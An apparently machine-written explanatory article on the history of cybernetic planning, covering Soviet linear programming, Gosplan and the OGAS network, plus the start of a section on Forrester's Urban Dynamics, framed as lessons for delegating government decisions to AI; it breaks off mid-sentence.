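# Cybernetic planning experiments and their lessons for delegating government decisions to AI

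## Governing by feedback and optimisation

Cybernetic planning is the use of computers, feedback and mathematical optimisation to steer an economy or a public service. Between 1959 and 1976 it attracted very different governments. Soviet scientists designed OGAS, a computer network for managing the whole economy. In the United States, the engineer Jay Forrester simulated the growth and decay of a city in *Urban Dynamics*. Analysts from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, built models for placing New York's fire companies. In Chile, Salvador Allende's socialist government began Project Cybersyn, which sent daily figures from nationalised factories to a central computer.

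These projects now serve as precedents, cautionary or encouraging, for governments that want to hand decisions to artificial intelligence. An optimiser is any procedure, human or machine, that searches for the action scoring highest on a stated objective, and none of the four projects was an optimiser with full authority to act on its own answers. Either officials decided whether to act on the computer's output, or the system never ran. The cases are therefore good evidence of how a faulty model misleads the people who rely on it and of what institutions do with advice, but they offer almost no evidence, cautionary or encouraging, of what happens when a machine governs unchecked.

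### Feedback, cybernetics and Ashby's law

Feedback is information about the results of an action, returned to whoever or whatever chooses the next one. The usual example is a household thermostat. If it is set to 20 degrees, a sensor measures the room's temperature, a switch turns the heater on below 19.5 and off above 20.5, and the sensor then measures the effect. The thermostat has no model of what changes the temperature. An open window and a room full of guests both affect it only through the difference between the measured temperature and the target. A heater on a timer has no feedback, so it runs from six to eight however warm the room is.

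Delays can also make feedback loops go wrong. Radiators stay hot for a while after the thermostat switches them off, so the room overshoots its target temperature, and longer delays cause wider swings. A ministry that uses last year's figures to adjust next year's orders has the same problem on a larger scale.

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the study of feedback loops cybernetics, from the Greek word for a steersman. He had already written an essay with Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow arguing that purposive behaviour could be studied scientifically. Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, trace how sociologists and anthropologists took up the idea at the Macy conferences of 1946 to 1953. Medina (2015), in *Rethinking algorithmic regulation*, describes the field's move away from linear cause and effect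 towards "circular causality". Cybernetics developed differently in each country. American cybernetics centred on defence and British cybernetics on the brain. In the Soviet Union it became a way to make the social sciences more "scientific", and it contributed to the use of computers in a highly centralised economy.

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, supplied the theorem that later planners cited most. His law of requisite variety concerns a controller with too few responses. Take the thermostat again, with a heater but no cooler, through three kinds of weather:

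| Weather | Heater off | Heater on |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | too cold | right |
| Mild | right | too hot |
| Hot | too hot | far too hot |

With only a heater, the best possible policy is to turn it on in cold weather and leave it off otherwise. The room is then at the right temperature on cold and mild days but too hot on hot ones. Better switching can't fix that, but adding cooling as a third response would.

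Ashby proved the general case. Suppose that under any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, as they do in each column above. A controller with *c* responses facing *r* disturbances then cannot reduce the number of distinct outcomes below *r/c*. Here that is 3/2, so at least two outcomes must remain. With variety measured in logarithms, the law reads

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

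The result follows from the possible ways of filling in a table, so it holds however fast the computer is. Ashby also drew the political lesson that Hitler could regulate Germany only as much as one man can, however total his power looked.

*The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in an online reference work on cybernetics, gives the example of a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, more random movement or less. Buffering, such as that provided by a house's thick walls, also reduces variety without any response. Ashby had allowed for buffering by subtracting a further term for the variety that the surroundings absorb unaided. Such examples are therefore an objection to the law as a slogan more than to the theorem itself. A ministry whose only means of controlling a thousand factories is a monthly output order can add other controls, hold stocks to absorb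 shocks, or let factory managers respond for themselves.

### A bus service as an optimisation problem

A thermostat's target is a single number that somebody dials in. Public services rarely have one, and the vocabulary of optimisation exists to say what the target is. Imagine a city with 12 buses and two routes. A round trip takes an hour on either route, so *n* buses run 60/*n* minutes apart, and a passenger who turns up at random waits 30/*n* minutes on average. Route A carries 900 passengers an hour and route B carries 100. With *a* buses on the first and *b* on the second, the passengers' total waiting time in each hour is

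W = 900 × 30/*a* + 100 × 30/*b*, with *a* + *b* = 12.

W is the objective function, the formula that defines what counts as better. An optimiser tries to raise or lower this function, and here the aim is to lower it. The requirement that *a* and *b* add up to 12 is a constraint, a limit that any acceptable answer must meet. With an even split, W is 5,000 passenger-minutes an hour. With nine buses on A and three on B, it is 4,000, lower than with any other split. Linear programming solves much larger problems of this type when the objective and constraints are all simple weighted sums.

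The answer leaves passengers on route B waiting an average of ten minutes, while those on route A wait a little over three. If the council instead wants to minimise the longer average wait, six and six is best, at five minutes each. Or it can keep W and add a constraint that no route's average wait may exceed eight minutes, which gives eight and four, with a W of 4,125. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer any of these, so whoever writes the objective is choosing between the interests of the two neighbourhoods, perhaps without noticing.

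Nobody records when each passenger reaches a stop, so the city will probably use a proxy for waiting time, meaning an easier measure that stands in for it, such as the share of buses that leave the terminus on time. This share may track waiting time well enough until managers' bonuses depend on it. Drivers can then leave on time and skip stops to stay on schedule. The tendency of a measure to become less reliable when people are under pressure to improve it is usually called Goodhart's law. Cybersyn's designers also used a proxy. They wanted to follow worker satisfaction and, as Medina reports, used the percentage of workers present on a given day. That percentage could mislead them, since satisfied workers might be absent because of illness and unhappy ones might come in because they needed the wages.

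Model misspecification is an error in a model's structure, such as a missing cause or a wrong boundary, which better data on the included variables cannot repair. The formula for W is misspecified because it treats the number of passengers as fixed, whereas some people who face a ten-minute wait will buy a car. Suppose half of route B's passengers leave. The planner recounts, finds 50 an hour, reruns the calculation and gets a new optimum of ten buses on the other route and two on route B. Waits on route B rise to fifteen minutes and more people leave. Each recount is accurate but makes the cut look justified, because the formula omits the effect of service on demand.

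The remaining kind of failure, political capture, can occur without any error. It happens when a group serving its own interests controls a system's goals, data or use of results. A councillor from route A's district might have the minutes of A's passengers weighted double. A depot manager might under-report breakdowns, or the mayor's office might commission ten runs of the model and publish the one that supports a closure already agreed. Capture is hard to separate from ordinary politics. An elected council that openly gives route B extra weight because its passengers are poor is doing its job, but opponents may still call that capture. It is usually more useful to ask who benefited, and whether the people affected could see and contest the choice, than whether politics was involved.

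In practice these failures overlap, and an observer who sees only a bad timetable cannot tell which one produced it. But they need different remedies. For example, improving the model does not stop a mayor from publishing only one run in ten.

### The calculation debate

The bus planner took as given the number of buses, the cost of running them and the value of a passenger's minute. Planning a whole economy means finding such numbers for every good and machine at once, and economists had argued for decades, before computers were much use, over whether a central authority could do this.

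Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, date the controversy from 1920, when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued against socialist planning in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. Mises granted that a socialist state could know what consumers wanted, since people would still trade their rations, and the rate at which they exchanged cigars for cigarettes would be informative. But if the community owns all the means of production, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices. Without those prices, Mises argued, planners would be "groping in the dark" because they could not compare the costs of different ways of making the same thing. A new railway, for example, would save some labour, coal and iron but use up others, and planners could not add these unlike quantities together to decide whether to build it or which route to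 choose. Counting hours of labour would not solve the problem, he argued, because two products may each take ten hours in total while one uses twice as much of a scarce material.

Mises conceded that an economy in which nothing ever changed could manage without calculation, by repeating what had worked. He also conceded that money is an imperfect measure even where markets exist, which means that a price can be a proxy measure too. For example, the builder of a waterworks can count lost tourist revenue but not the beauty of the waterfall the scheme would spoil.

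One reply was that prices could be calculated mathematically. Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had shown that the equilibrium of a socialist economy could be written as a system of simultaneous equations. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of them in practice. In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, the Polish economist Oskar Lange (1936) proposed that a Central Planning Board could instead find the prices by trial and error. The board announces a set of prices, and managers of state enterprises, workers and consumers all make their decisions at those prices. The board then raises the price of any good for which demand exceeds supply, lowers the price of any good for which supply exceeds demand, and repeats the process. Lange wrote, in a passage that Quotewise reproduces, that a real board would start from the prices it inherited and make relatively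 small adjustments.

The board responds to a shortage as a thermostat responds to a cold room. Like a thermostat, it takes time to adjust, and the right prices may change while the board is still looking for them. Mises's point about a changing economy therefore still holds, in a weaker form.

In *Socialist Calculation* (1940), Hayek declared two older proposals dead, planning in physical units and having the planners compute all values themselves, which left Lange's scheme still in contention. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that economists had mistaken the problem. Given complete information about resources and preferences, finding the best plan is a matter of logic, but no single mind ever has that information. It is scattered among people in often contradictory pieces, such as knowledge of a half-idle machine, of surplus stock that could cover an interruption, or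 of which tramp steamers are sailing with empty holds. Statistics lose most of it because statisticians must group together things that differ in place and quality. Hayek concluded that decisions must be left to the "man on the spot", who also needs some information about the wider economy.

Price changes transmit news about supply and demand. If a source of tin fails or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and users everywhere economise, though hardly any of them need to know which happened. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications network, and its users to engineers watching a few dials. It is also a feedback system, but it has no central controller.

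Later accounts often describe the knowledge in Hayek's argument as tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to put it into words. The 1945 essay does not use the term, and most of its examples are of knowledge that people could put into words. A warehouse manager can report surplus stock, but nobody at the centre knows to ask, or the report arrives too late. Better communications could in principle solve that problem. It is much less clear that they could convey knowledge that is tacit in the strict sense, such as a foreman's feel for an unreliable machine. Much of the argument about computers depends on how much economic knowledge is of each type.

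Lange promised to answer Hayek's 1940 article but did not do so for a quarter of a century. Kowalik (1987), in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society*, reports that by 1945 Lange considered his original study too far from his current views to revise, and suggests that he had moved towards a mixed economy with a full market. In his 1967 answer, Lange argued that an electronic computer could solve the equations in less than a second, and he described the market as a computing device from before electronics, though he admitted that some economic processes were too complex for any computer. His answer is a strong reply to the objection that planners would have to solve thousands of equations, but it does not address Hayek's 1945 argument about where the numbers in those equations would come from.

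Historians have changed their minds about who won the socialist calculation debate. According to *The Scope of Analysis in the Socialist Calculation Debate* (MacKenzie, 2011), early histories credited Lange with proving that officials could find equilibrium prices, while revised histories faulted him for leaving out the entrepreneurs who move prices. *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) reopened the question in light of later computers.

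### Four degrees of delegation

Lange's board was to set prices by itself, but most real systems had far less authority. The degree of delegation is how much a system is allowed to do: monitor, simulate, recommend, or decide. In the bus example, a program monitors if it shows which buses are late, and simulates if it estimates next year's waits should route B lose a bus. It recommends if it proposes nine and three for a manager to sign, and decides if it dispatches the buses itself. Recommending and deciding can be hard to tell apart, since a manager who signs every proposal unread has effectively delegated the decision.

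| System | Main function | Degree of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Project Cybersyn | Collected factory data and flagged abnormal figures | Mainly monitor |
| *Urban Dynamics* | Computed how a model city would respond to policies | Simulate |
| RAND fire models | Compared sites and numbers of fire companies | Recommend |
| OGAS | Would have linked planning computers across the Soviet Union | Never built as planned |

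It is debatable whether Cybersyn was an early case of algorithmic regulation, as Medina treats it. The publisher Tim O'Reilly uses that term for government that sets a goal, measures results in real time and lets algorithms adjust its actions. Cybersyn included forecasting software and an economic simulator, but people decided how to respond to the software's alerts. The coup of 11 September 1973 ended the work while it was still in its initial stages.

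*Urban Dynamics* belongs to system dynamics, Forrester's method of simulating a system as stocks, flows and feedback loops. It produced a set of curves for a hypothetical city, and no department was waiting to act on them. The RAND models came closest to real decisions, because New York officials wanted advice on which fire companies to move or close. OGAS had the most ambitious plan of the four but produced no results, so its history mainly covers what Soviet planners already did by hand, what the mathematicians offered them, and why the ministries rejected the network.

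## Soviet mathematical planning and the OGAS network, 1939–1982

Soviet planners worked with balances long before they had computers. For each important material, Gosplan, the state planning committee, listed how much the country expected to produce and how much each user would need, then adjusted the figures until the totals matched. This was difficult because industries use one another's products. Suppose a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal to make, and a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel in props and machinery. The government wants 90 tonnes of steel and 50 tonnes of coal for other uses. Making 90 tonnes of steel takes 45 tonnes of coal, so the coal target rises to 95. Mining 95 tonnes of coal takes 9.5 tonnes of steel, so the steel target rises to 99.5, which in turn requires more coal. The corrections get smaller each time, and both targets settle at 100 tonnes.

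Input–output analysis, which the Russian-born economist Wassily Leontief developed in the United States, replaces these rounds of correction with simultaneous equations. If *s* and *c* are the total outputs of steel and coal, then

*s* = 0.1*c* + 90 and *c* = 0.5*s* + 50.

For many products, the equations become *x* = *Ax* + *d*, where *x* lists the total outputs, *A* is a table of how much of each product goes into making a unit of every other, and *d* lists what must be left over. Clerks with mechanical calculators could not solve them for hundreds of products, and usually managed only a few rounds of correction before the plan was due. In 1958 Isaac Brook, who ran a computer laboratory in Moscow, proposed using computers instead. Soviet statisticians compiled a version of table *A* for the 1959 economy.

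A balanced plan can still be a poor one. The table has only one recipe for each product, so planners can't use it to choose between recipes or to decide what to make. Its figures also depend on what enterprises report. If the steelworks claim, as a precaution, to need 0.6 tonnes of coal for each tonne of steel, the coal target rises from 100 to about 111.

### The prices inside a plan

Leonid Kantorovich, a mathematician in Leningrad, found a method for making such choices while advising a plywood laboratory. The laboratory asked for his help in 1938, according to his Nobel prize autobiography, *Leonid Vitaliyevich Kantorovich*. It had eight peeling machines, which differed in how fast they peeled each of five kinds of wood, and its engineers wanted as much peeled wood as possible in fixed proportions (Gardner 1990, *L. V. Kantorovich*). Kantorovich soon recognised that sowing fields, cutting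 materials and routing freight posed problems of the same mathematical form. His 1939 booklet set out the main ideas of what economists now call linear programming.

A smaller example shows how it works. A factory makes *x* units of one product, worth 3 each, and *y* units of another, worth 2 each. A unit of either takes one tonne of steel, and the factory has 100 tonnes. The first product takes two hours of labour and the second takes one, and the factory has 150 hours. The problem is to maximise 3*x* + 2*y* subject to

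*x* + *y* ≤ 100 (steel) and 2*x* + *y* ≤ 150 (labour).

With constraints like these, at least one corner of the range of possible plans is always as good as any other plan. There are three corners here, apart from making nothing.

| Plan | Steel used | Labour used | Value, 3*x* + 2*y* | Weight, *x* + 3*y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 75, *y* = 0 | 75 | 150 | 225 | 75 |
| *x* = 50, *y* = 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 200 |
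| *x* = 0, *y* = 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 300 |

The best plan is to make 50 of each, worth 250. Any plan uses *x* + *y* tonnes of steel and 2*x* + *y* hours of labour, and these two numbers add up to 3*x* + 2*y*, which is the plan's value. Since the factory has only 100 tonnes and 150 hours, no plan can be worth more than 250.

Each tonne and each hour counted for 1 in that sum, and those weights are the shadow prices of steel and labour. A resource's shadow price is how much the value of the best plan would rise with one more unit of it. With 101 tonnes of steel, the best plan is 49 of the first product and 52 of the second. With 151 hours of labour instead, it is 51 and 49. Both plans are worth 251. The prices hold only within limits. Once the factory has 150 tonnes of steel, more steel adds nothing to the plan's value, because there is no labour left to work it.

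Shadow prices let people judge a new idea without recalculating the whole plan. Say an engineer proposes a third product, worth 4, that takes three tonnes of steel and two hours of labour. At the shadow prices its inputs cost 5, so the factory should not make it. Shadow prices therefore answer part of Mises's objection that planners without market prices could not add unlike quantities. Kantorovich's method derives the rates for adding them from the plan itself, provided somebody already knows what the products are worth, what inputs each one needs and how much of each input is available. It leaves open Hayek's question of how anyone at the centre would come to know these things.

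Kantorovich's own method of finding the prices looks much like that of Lange's planning board. In Gardner's example, two machines must peel equal amounts of two woods. One machine can peel 10 units of either wood, and the other can peel 20 units of wood A or 40 of wood B. The trial prices start at 5 for A and 3 for B, and each machine does whichever job is worth more. The slower machine peels A, worth 50 rather than 30, and the faster one peels B, worth 120 rather than 100. That yields 10 units of A and 40 of B, so A is short. Raising A's price to 6 makes the faster machine's output worth 120 either way, so it can divide its time equally between the two woods. The result is 20 units of each, the most that any plan can achieve.

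Lange's board was to adjust prices in a real economy, while Kantorovich adjusted his on paper. Gardner points out that Kantorovich had no general rule for which price to change when there were many products, and no proof that the search would end. The American mathematician George Dantzig's simplex method later provided a dependable procedure. Kantorovich's argument also assumes that a mixture of two workable plans is workable. A shift can be split between two kinds of wood, but half a railway is useless, so these prices can mislead when the choice is about a large project that can't be divided.

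### Gosplan's objections

Kantorovich wanted to plan the whole country this way. Boldyrev and Düppe's *Programming the USSR* follows his attempts to persuade the planners. In 1942 he wrote a less mathematical account of the method, and his friend Sergei Sobolev, a well-connected mathematician, sent it to Gosplan. Kantorovich later recalled a statistician there objecting that "the fascist Pareto" also talked about an optimum. In 1944 Vladimir Starovsky, the head of Gosplan's statistical agency, replied that the proposals could not be used in practice. Kantorovich thought it dangerous to continue and left national planning alone until after Stalin's death.

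A colleague tried again on his behalf in 1954, promising that the method would raise national output by 50 to 70 per cent. Starovsky and another official turned the proposal down. They objected on ideological grounds, because prices that depended on scarce steel as well as on labour contradicted the doctrine that labour alone creates value. They also thought the calculation would need far too much information and computing power. They would accept the method for freight and for cutting materials, at the level of a province or an industry.

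The practical objection was a good one in 1954, and it resembles Hayek's. Nobody had evidence for a gain near 50 per cent. Kantorovich did have evidence of savings at particular plants, and one case shows the difficulty of optimising a single plant inside an economy that ran on other principles. Between 1948 and 1950 the geometer V. A. Zalgaller, working under his guidance, used linear programming to cut steel sheets at a Leningrad railway-carriage works, and Kantorovich reports that it saved material. Gardner, retelling an account by the economist Aron Katsenelinboigen, adds that scrap fell by half. Steel plants in the region then had much less scrap to use, and the party headquarters in Leningrad summoned Kantorovich for allegedly sabotaging the economy. The military rescued him because it needed him for its atomic programme.

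The evidence for the summons is Katsenelinboigen's account. Kantorovich's autobiography does not mention it, but a Soviet citizen publishing abroad in the 1970s would have been very unlikely to do so. The mechanism is plausible in any case, because wasting less steel benefited the country but deprived the steel plants of waste they had been relying on. Boldyrev and Düppe explain that the mathematics suggested that optimising one plant would succeed only if the national plan followed the same logic.

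A school of economists took up that larger aim in the 1960s under the name Optimal Functioning of the Socialist Economy (SOFE). It grew out of Kantorovich's laboratory in Novosibirsk, which opened in 1960, and had allies at a new economics and mathematics institute in Moscow. Its members wanted a national plan with an explicit objective function, and they wanted enterprises to be guided by the plan's shadow prices. Kantorovich had by then renamed these prices "objectively determined valuations", partly to keep them from being seen as a rival to Marx's theory of value. He won the Lenin Prize in 1965 and shared the Nobel prize in economics in 1975.

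The school had much more prestige than influence on actual planning. According to Gardner, explicit programming was mostly confined to transport and similar problems, although Kantorovich was proud of having persuaded planners to put a price on land, water and forests, which they had treated as free. Gardner's main criticism is that the school never dealt with the information problems of Soviet planning, which began with the way the state judged its factories.

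### Rewarding the wrong quantity

A plan indicator is a quantity, such as tonnes produced, by which Soviet authorities judged and rewarded an enterprise. In the earlier example, the factory has 100 tonnes of steel and 150 hours of labour. If a unit of the first product weighs 1 and a unit of the second weighs 3, a manager whose bonus depends on weight will maximise *x* + 3*y*. The manager will therefore make 100 units of the second product and none of the first, as shown in the last column of the table. Weight rises from 200 to 300, but true value falls from 250 to 200 and 50 hours of labour go unused.

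The shadow prices are also wrong. One more tonne of steel now adds 3 to the objective, and one more hour of labour adds nothing. A ministry that relied on these prices would conclude that extra labour at the factory had no value and would send it more steel.

Soviet managers found this kind of solution without computers. When ministries set targets for nails or sheet metal in tonnes, factories made them heavy, and when the targets were for number or area, factories made the nails small and the sheet metal thin. The Soviet press joked and complained about this for decades. It is a standard example of Goodhart's law, but managers also had tricks that worked with any indicator, so the obvious remedy of choosing a better one would not have been enough.

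Hiding capacity was one of them. Suppose the manager admits to having 130 hours of labour instead of 150. The ministry's best plan is then 30 units of the first product and 70 of the second, worth 230, and the factory can meet it with 20 hours to spare for a late delivery or a broken machine. A manager who revealed the factory's true capacity by producing 250 would collect a bonus this year, but the ministry would use 250 as the starting point for next year's target, a practice economists call the ratchet. Managers therefore do better to beat the plan only slightly, if at all, so the ministry's files continue to understate what the factory can do. An optimiser working from those files would return 230 as the maximum, however powerful the computer.

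Officials could also invent output. Moscow demanded ever larger cotton harvests from Soviet Uzbekistan, and through the 1970s and into the 1980s the republic's leaders reported cotton that nobody had grown, for which the state paid. Farms, processing plants and party officials all took part, and textile mills elsewhere in the country took bribes to sign for deliveries that never arrived. Investigators began to uncover the fraud in 1983. In the case of the heavy nails, the fault lies in using weight as the proxy measure. Tonnes of raw cotton were a reasonable measure of a harvest, but the reports were false.

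### Kitov's two letters

Anatoly Kitov, an engineer-colonel who had founded the Defence Ministry's first computing centre, thought that computers could reform the whole apparatus. In January 1959 he wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposing to put computers in large factories and government departments, then link them into bigger groups, and finally form a single automated system to manage the economy. He expected this to reduce administrative staff and make some agencies unnecessary. Since the agencies were bound to resist, he asked for a new state body to carry out the change. *Anatoly Ivanovich Kitov* (Shilov and Kitov, 2021), which Kitov's son co-edited, reprints an essay on the episode by the historian Slava Gerovitch and several of Kitov's own papers.

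Leonid Brezhnev, then a secretary of the party's Central Committee, had a commission look into the proposal. In December 1959 the government ordered the development of new computers for economic analysis, planning and statistics, but left out the network and the reorganisation, which were Kitov's main points.

Kitov had by then sent Khrushchev a bolder plan. He wanted the armed forces to run a network of powerful computing centres that would solve economic problems in peacetime and military ones in wartime. He also criticised the Defence Ministry for being slow to adopt computers. The Central Committee sent the plan to the ministry for review. A commission there rejected it, saying that a single network could not do both jobs efficiently. In June 1960 Kitov lost his party membership and his post.

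The commission had a point, since planners could not rely on a network they might lose at the first alarm. But it was also judging an attack on its own ministry. Kitov believed that people in power were afraid of becoming redundant, and Gerovitch suggests that the generals may also have feared taking the blame for the civilian economy. Kitov continued to publish, and in a 1960 article he and two eminent allies promised that computers would cut supply planning from three or four months to three days. But officials at Gosplan, which had taken over Brook's institute, pushed Brook out after he said openly that the party's system of management responded quickly but lacked feedback.

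Soviet cybernetics alarmed American officials more than it appealed to most Soviet officials. The CIA set up a section to study it, and in October 1962 an adviser to President Kennedy warned in a secret memorandum that by 1970 the Soviet Union might be running whole industries with computers that learned from feedback.

### Glushkov's network

Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, knew what had happened to Kitov and made sure he had a patron before he began. In November 1962 Alexei Kosygin, then a deputy premier, told him to start work on a computerised system for managing the economy. Much of what happened next is known from an account Glushkov dictated to his daughter in hospital on 10 and 11 January 1982, less than three weeks before he died. Malinovsky (2010) prints it with his own commentary in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*. The account is partisan and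 sometimes careless. The printed text, for example, places a document for the 1981 party congress before a meeting held in 1970. Glushkov also suspected the CIA of turning the Soviet leadership against computers, but offered no evidence.

To prepare his proposal, Glushkov spent a week studying the Central Statistical Administration, sat in on Gosplan's work, and visited at least a hundred factories, mines and farms in 1963 alone. The economist Vasily Nemchinov had suggested a set of large computing centres where planners would bring their problems and collect the answers, but Glushkov wanted the machines to exchange data directly. His draft had about 20,000 local centres at enterprises and ministries and about a hundred main centres in industrial cities, with fast lines between them. Later descriptions add a third tier, a national centre in Moscow. Glushkov also designed mathematical models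 for managing the economy and a system of electronic money, which he took out after the president of the Academy of Sciences called it too controversial.

The system's most radical feature was to let an authorised user reach any record from any point in the network. At the time, factories reported to ministries and statisticians, who added the figures together before passing them on. With Glushkov's system, an official at Gosplan could have looked up one factory's stock of steel. This would have partly answered Hayek's complaint that statistics lose local detail, though it would not have exposed a manager who entered 130 hours instead of 150. It would also have weakened every office whose importance came from collecting figures and sending them upwards.

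Historians cite costs of both 5 billion and 20 billion roubles for the programme. In Glushkov's own account, the whole programme would cost 20 billion over three five-year periods, including 5 billion in the first. He expected the first 5 billion to pay for itself within five years, and the programme to bring in at least 100 billion over fifteen. He also told Kosygin that it would be more complicated than the space and nuclear programmes combined. Nobody can now check the 100 billion forecast, because a reviewing commission removed the economic part of the project and the authorities burned it as secret, without letting the institute keep a copy.

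### From the statisticians to the Politburo

The most determined opponent in these years was Starovsky, the official who had twice refused Kantorovich. He now ran the Central Statistical Administration, and he argued that his organisation, which dated from Lenin's time, already gave the government the information it needed. In November 1964 the government handed him the project to revise. His staff counted the documents that reached two remote regional offices and calculated how fast a computer would need to be to process them. The commission that reviewed their version complained that it contained statistics but no planning. Gosplan then took over the project. By 1968, according to Glushkov, Gosplan had produced no design, only a decree that let each ministry build its own system, on the theory that the systems would eventually merge.

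Glushkov had good reason to portray his rivals as obstructive, but Kitov's account is similar. In a 1985 letter to Mikhail Gorbachev, which Shilov and Kitov reproduce, he recalled a feud between the Statistical Administration and Gosplan over who would own the network, and another among three ministries and the Academy of Sciences over who would develop the computers.

News of ARPANET, the American network that linked its first computers in 1969, revived the project. Glushkov begged Andrei Kirilenko, a senior party secretary, not to appoint another commission. Kirilenko appointed one anyway, under Vladimir Kirillin, the head of the State Committee on Science and Technology. The commission proposed building the system, by then called OGAS, and creating a powerful new state committee to run it. By Glushkov's account, every member agreed except the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov.

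CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* dates the decisive Politburo meeting to 1 October 1970. Glushkov gave no date but remembered that Kosygin, by then premier, was away at Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser's funeral, which was held that day. Brezhnev, now the party leader, was also absent. Garbuzov told the meeting about a poultry farm near Minsk where a computer turned on music when a hen laid an egg. He said the country should automate all its poultry farms before considering a system for the whole state.

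The Politburo adopted a counterproposal to set up a department inside Kirillin's existing state committee instead of creating a new committee. The government would build computing centres without the economic models that were supposed to run on them. Mikhail Suslov, who chaired the meeting, admitted that this might be a mistake. Glushkov replied that economic trouble would force them to return to the question in the second half of the decade. Two years later, Glushkov heard that Garbuzov had privately made a more serious argument to Kosygin, that the party's Central Committee would use the new body to monitor the decisions of Kosygin and his ministers. This is hearsay, but it would explain why Kosygin gave up a project he had started.

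The ministries instead built many separate systems. Glushkov's institute had already shown that a single factory could use one, when a team of fifteen spent two years installing a management system at a television factory in Lvov. A later system for engineering plants was meant to be the model for 600 more across nine defence ministries, but most of those ministries preferred their own designs. P2P Foundation's *OGAS* notes that the 1971 party congress endorsed only an expansion of local systems. Kitov told Gorbachev that these systems had grown up without coordination and delivered less than their sponsors expected, and that officials had then lost interest in the idea altogether.

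Not everyone calls this a failure. In an abstract reproduced in P2P Foundation's *History of the Automated Systems for Managing the National Economy*, Kitova and Kitov credit Kitov's and Glushkov's projects with influencing Russia's later digital economy. Santos Junior (2024), in *A Internyet comunista*, describes the proposals as partly rejected. That seems a fair description of 1970, when the Politburo accepted the computers but rejected the proposed changes to who would use them and for what. Glushkov had no doubt that he had lost. As he finished dictating his story in hospital, an assistant to the defence minister came to ask whether the minister could help, and Glushkov told him to ask for a tank.

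### Rivalry, markets or machines

Historians have mostly blamed institutions for the failure of OGAS. Yee (2017), reviewing Benjamin Peters's book *How Not to Network a Nation*, quotes Peters's conclusion that the story has "far less to do with the technology itself" than with the institutions and social networks around it. Gerovitch takes a similar view. *A lost cyber utopia* (2020) quotes his remark that the cyberneticians hoped to reform the government with a tool whose uses the government would define.

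The sequence of events supports them. The Central Committee sent Kitov's plan to the ministry it criticised, and the government sent Glushkov's to the agency it would have displaced. This was political capture, because interested parties gained control of the design before any system was built. However, most of the testimony comes from the men whose plans were rejected, and an official protecting a department may still be right. Starovsky had warned in 1954 that optimal planning would need more information than anyone could collect, and neither Kantorovich nor Glushkov ever showed that he was wrong.

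Glushkov put some of the blame on economists who preferred markets. He named Liberman, Belkin and Birman among his opponents, and complained that economists had told Kosygin their reform would cost no more than the paper for the decree, while his would cost billions. Kosygin's 1965 reform gave sales and profit more weight in judging enterprises. This rivalry helps explain why the network stalled in the mid-1960s. It explains much less about the 1970 decision, when the opposition came from the finance minister and the main beneficiaries were ministries that did not support markets.

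The cheap reform was not a real substitute either. If the official prices of the factory's two products are 1 and 3, but their true values are 3 and 2, a manager who maximises revenue will maximise *x* + 3*y* instead of 3*x* + 2*y*. Rewarding revenue at those prices is the same mistake as rewarding weight. The reformers needed correct prices as much as the planners did, and the Soviet Union had neither the markets nor the calculations to produce them.

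The technical obstacles were serious. Gerovitch lists unreliable peripheral equipment, a shortage of modems, poor telephone lines and an undeveloped software industry, but he doubts that they were decisive, since the Soviet bomb and space programmes had overcome much harder problems. The comparison is not quite fair, because those programmes needed small numbers of excellent machines, whereas OGAS needed tens of thousands of ordinary ones. In January 1970 the Soviet Union had about 5,500 working computers, against 62,500 in the United States, and Glushkov wanted 20,000 local centres. The network's rigid tiers may also have been a handicap. Times Higher Education's *How Not to Network a Nation*, another review of Peters, contrasts them with the flexible networks then being developed in the West. Technical limits do not explain why the Politburo refused, but they could easily have ruined the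 project if it had agreed.

Nobody built OGAS, so there are no plans or forecasts from it to compare with what happened. Malinovsky thinks it might have saved the Soviet economy, but that claim cannot be tested. The Soviet collapse also doesn't prove that computers cannot plan an economy, as some sceptics claim, because the Soviet Union never gave computers that job. The history is much better evidence about what happens before a system runs, including who gets to review a design and what agencies do when a network threatens their control of information.

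The factories and cotton farms also provide useful evidence about the data any such network would have carried. A national system could have caught some false reports by comparing what one enterprise reported sending with what another reported receiving. It would have had trouble catching the false Uzbek cotton reports, because the mills had taken bribes to sign for the cotton and the two sets of records would have matched.

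## Forrester's Urban Dynamics, a computer model of the city

Jay Forrester deliberately built his model of a city with hardly any statistics, whereas Viktor Glushkov had wanted figures from every factory in the Soviet Union. Forrester thought researchers had measured many separate facts about cities without working out how they affected one another. In *Urban Dynamics* (1969), he concluded that the usual American remedies for urban poverty, above all cheap housing, were making cities poorer.

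Forrester was an electrical engineer who had invented a form of computer memory before he moved to the management school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He founded system dynamics there in 1956 and applied it to companies. He came to study cities because John Collins, who had been mayor of Boston for eight years, happened to move into the office next to his. Collins became a professor at MIT in February 1968, according to a passage by Forrester in *Dynamics of Urban Systems* (2019). He had had polio and walked with two canes, so he needed an office near a lift that he could reach by car, and the one next to Forrester's was free.

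*How the Urban Decay Crisis Was Solved* quotes at length from a 1989 talk in which Forrester described how the model began. Collins's accounts of Boston reminded him of executives explaining their companies' troubles, persuasive but incomplete. He suggested that they build a model together, and asked for advisers who had struggled with cities themselves instead of studying them. Collins could get almost anyone in Boston's politics or business to give up their Wednesday afternoons, and the model came out of those meetings. The meetings were a better way to learn how officials and employers behave than how low-income families decide where to live, and the model's main conclusions depend on how those families decide.

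### Nine stocks on a fixed area of land

In system dynamics, a stock is anything that accumulates, such as houses or people, and a flow is the rate at which something enters or leaves a stock. The computer moves forward in short steps and updates each stock with the equation

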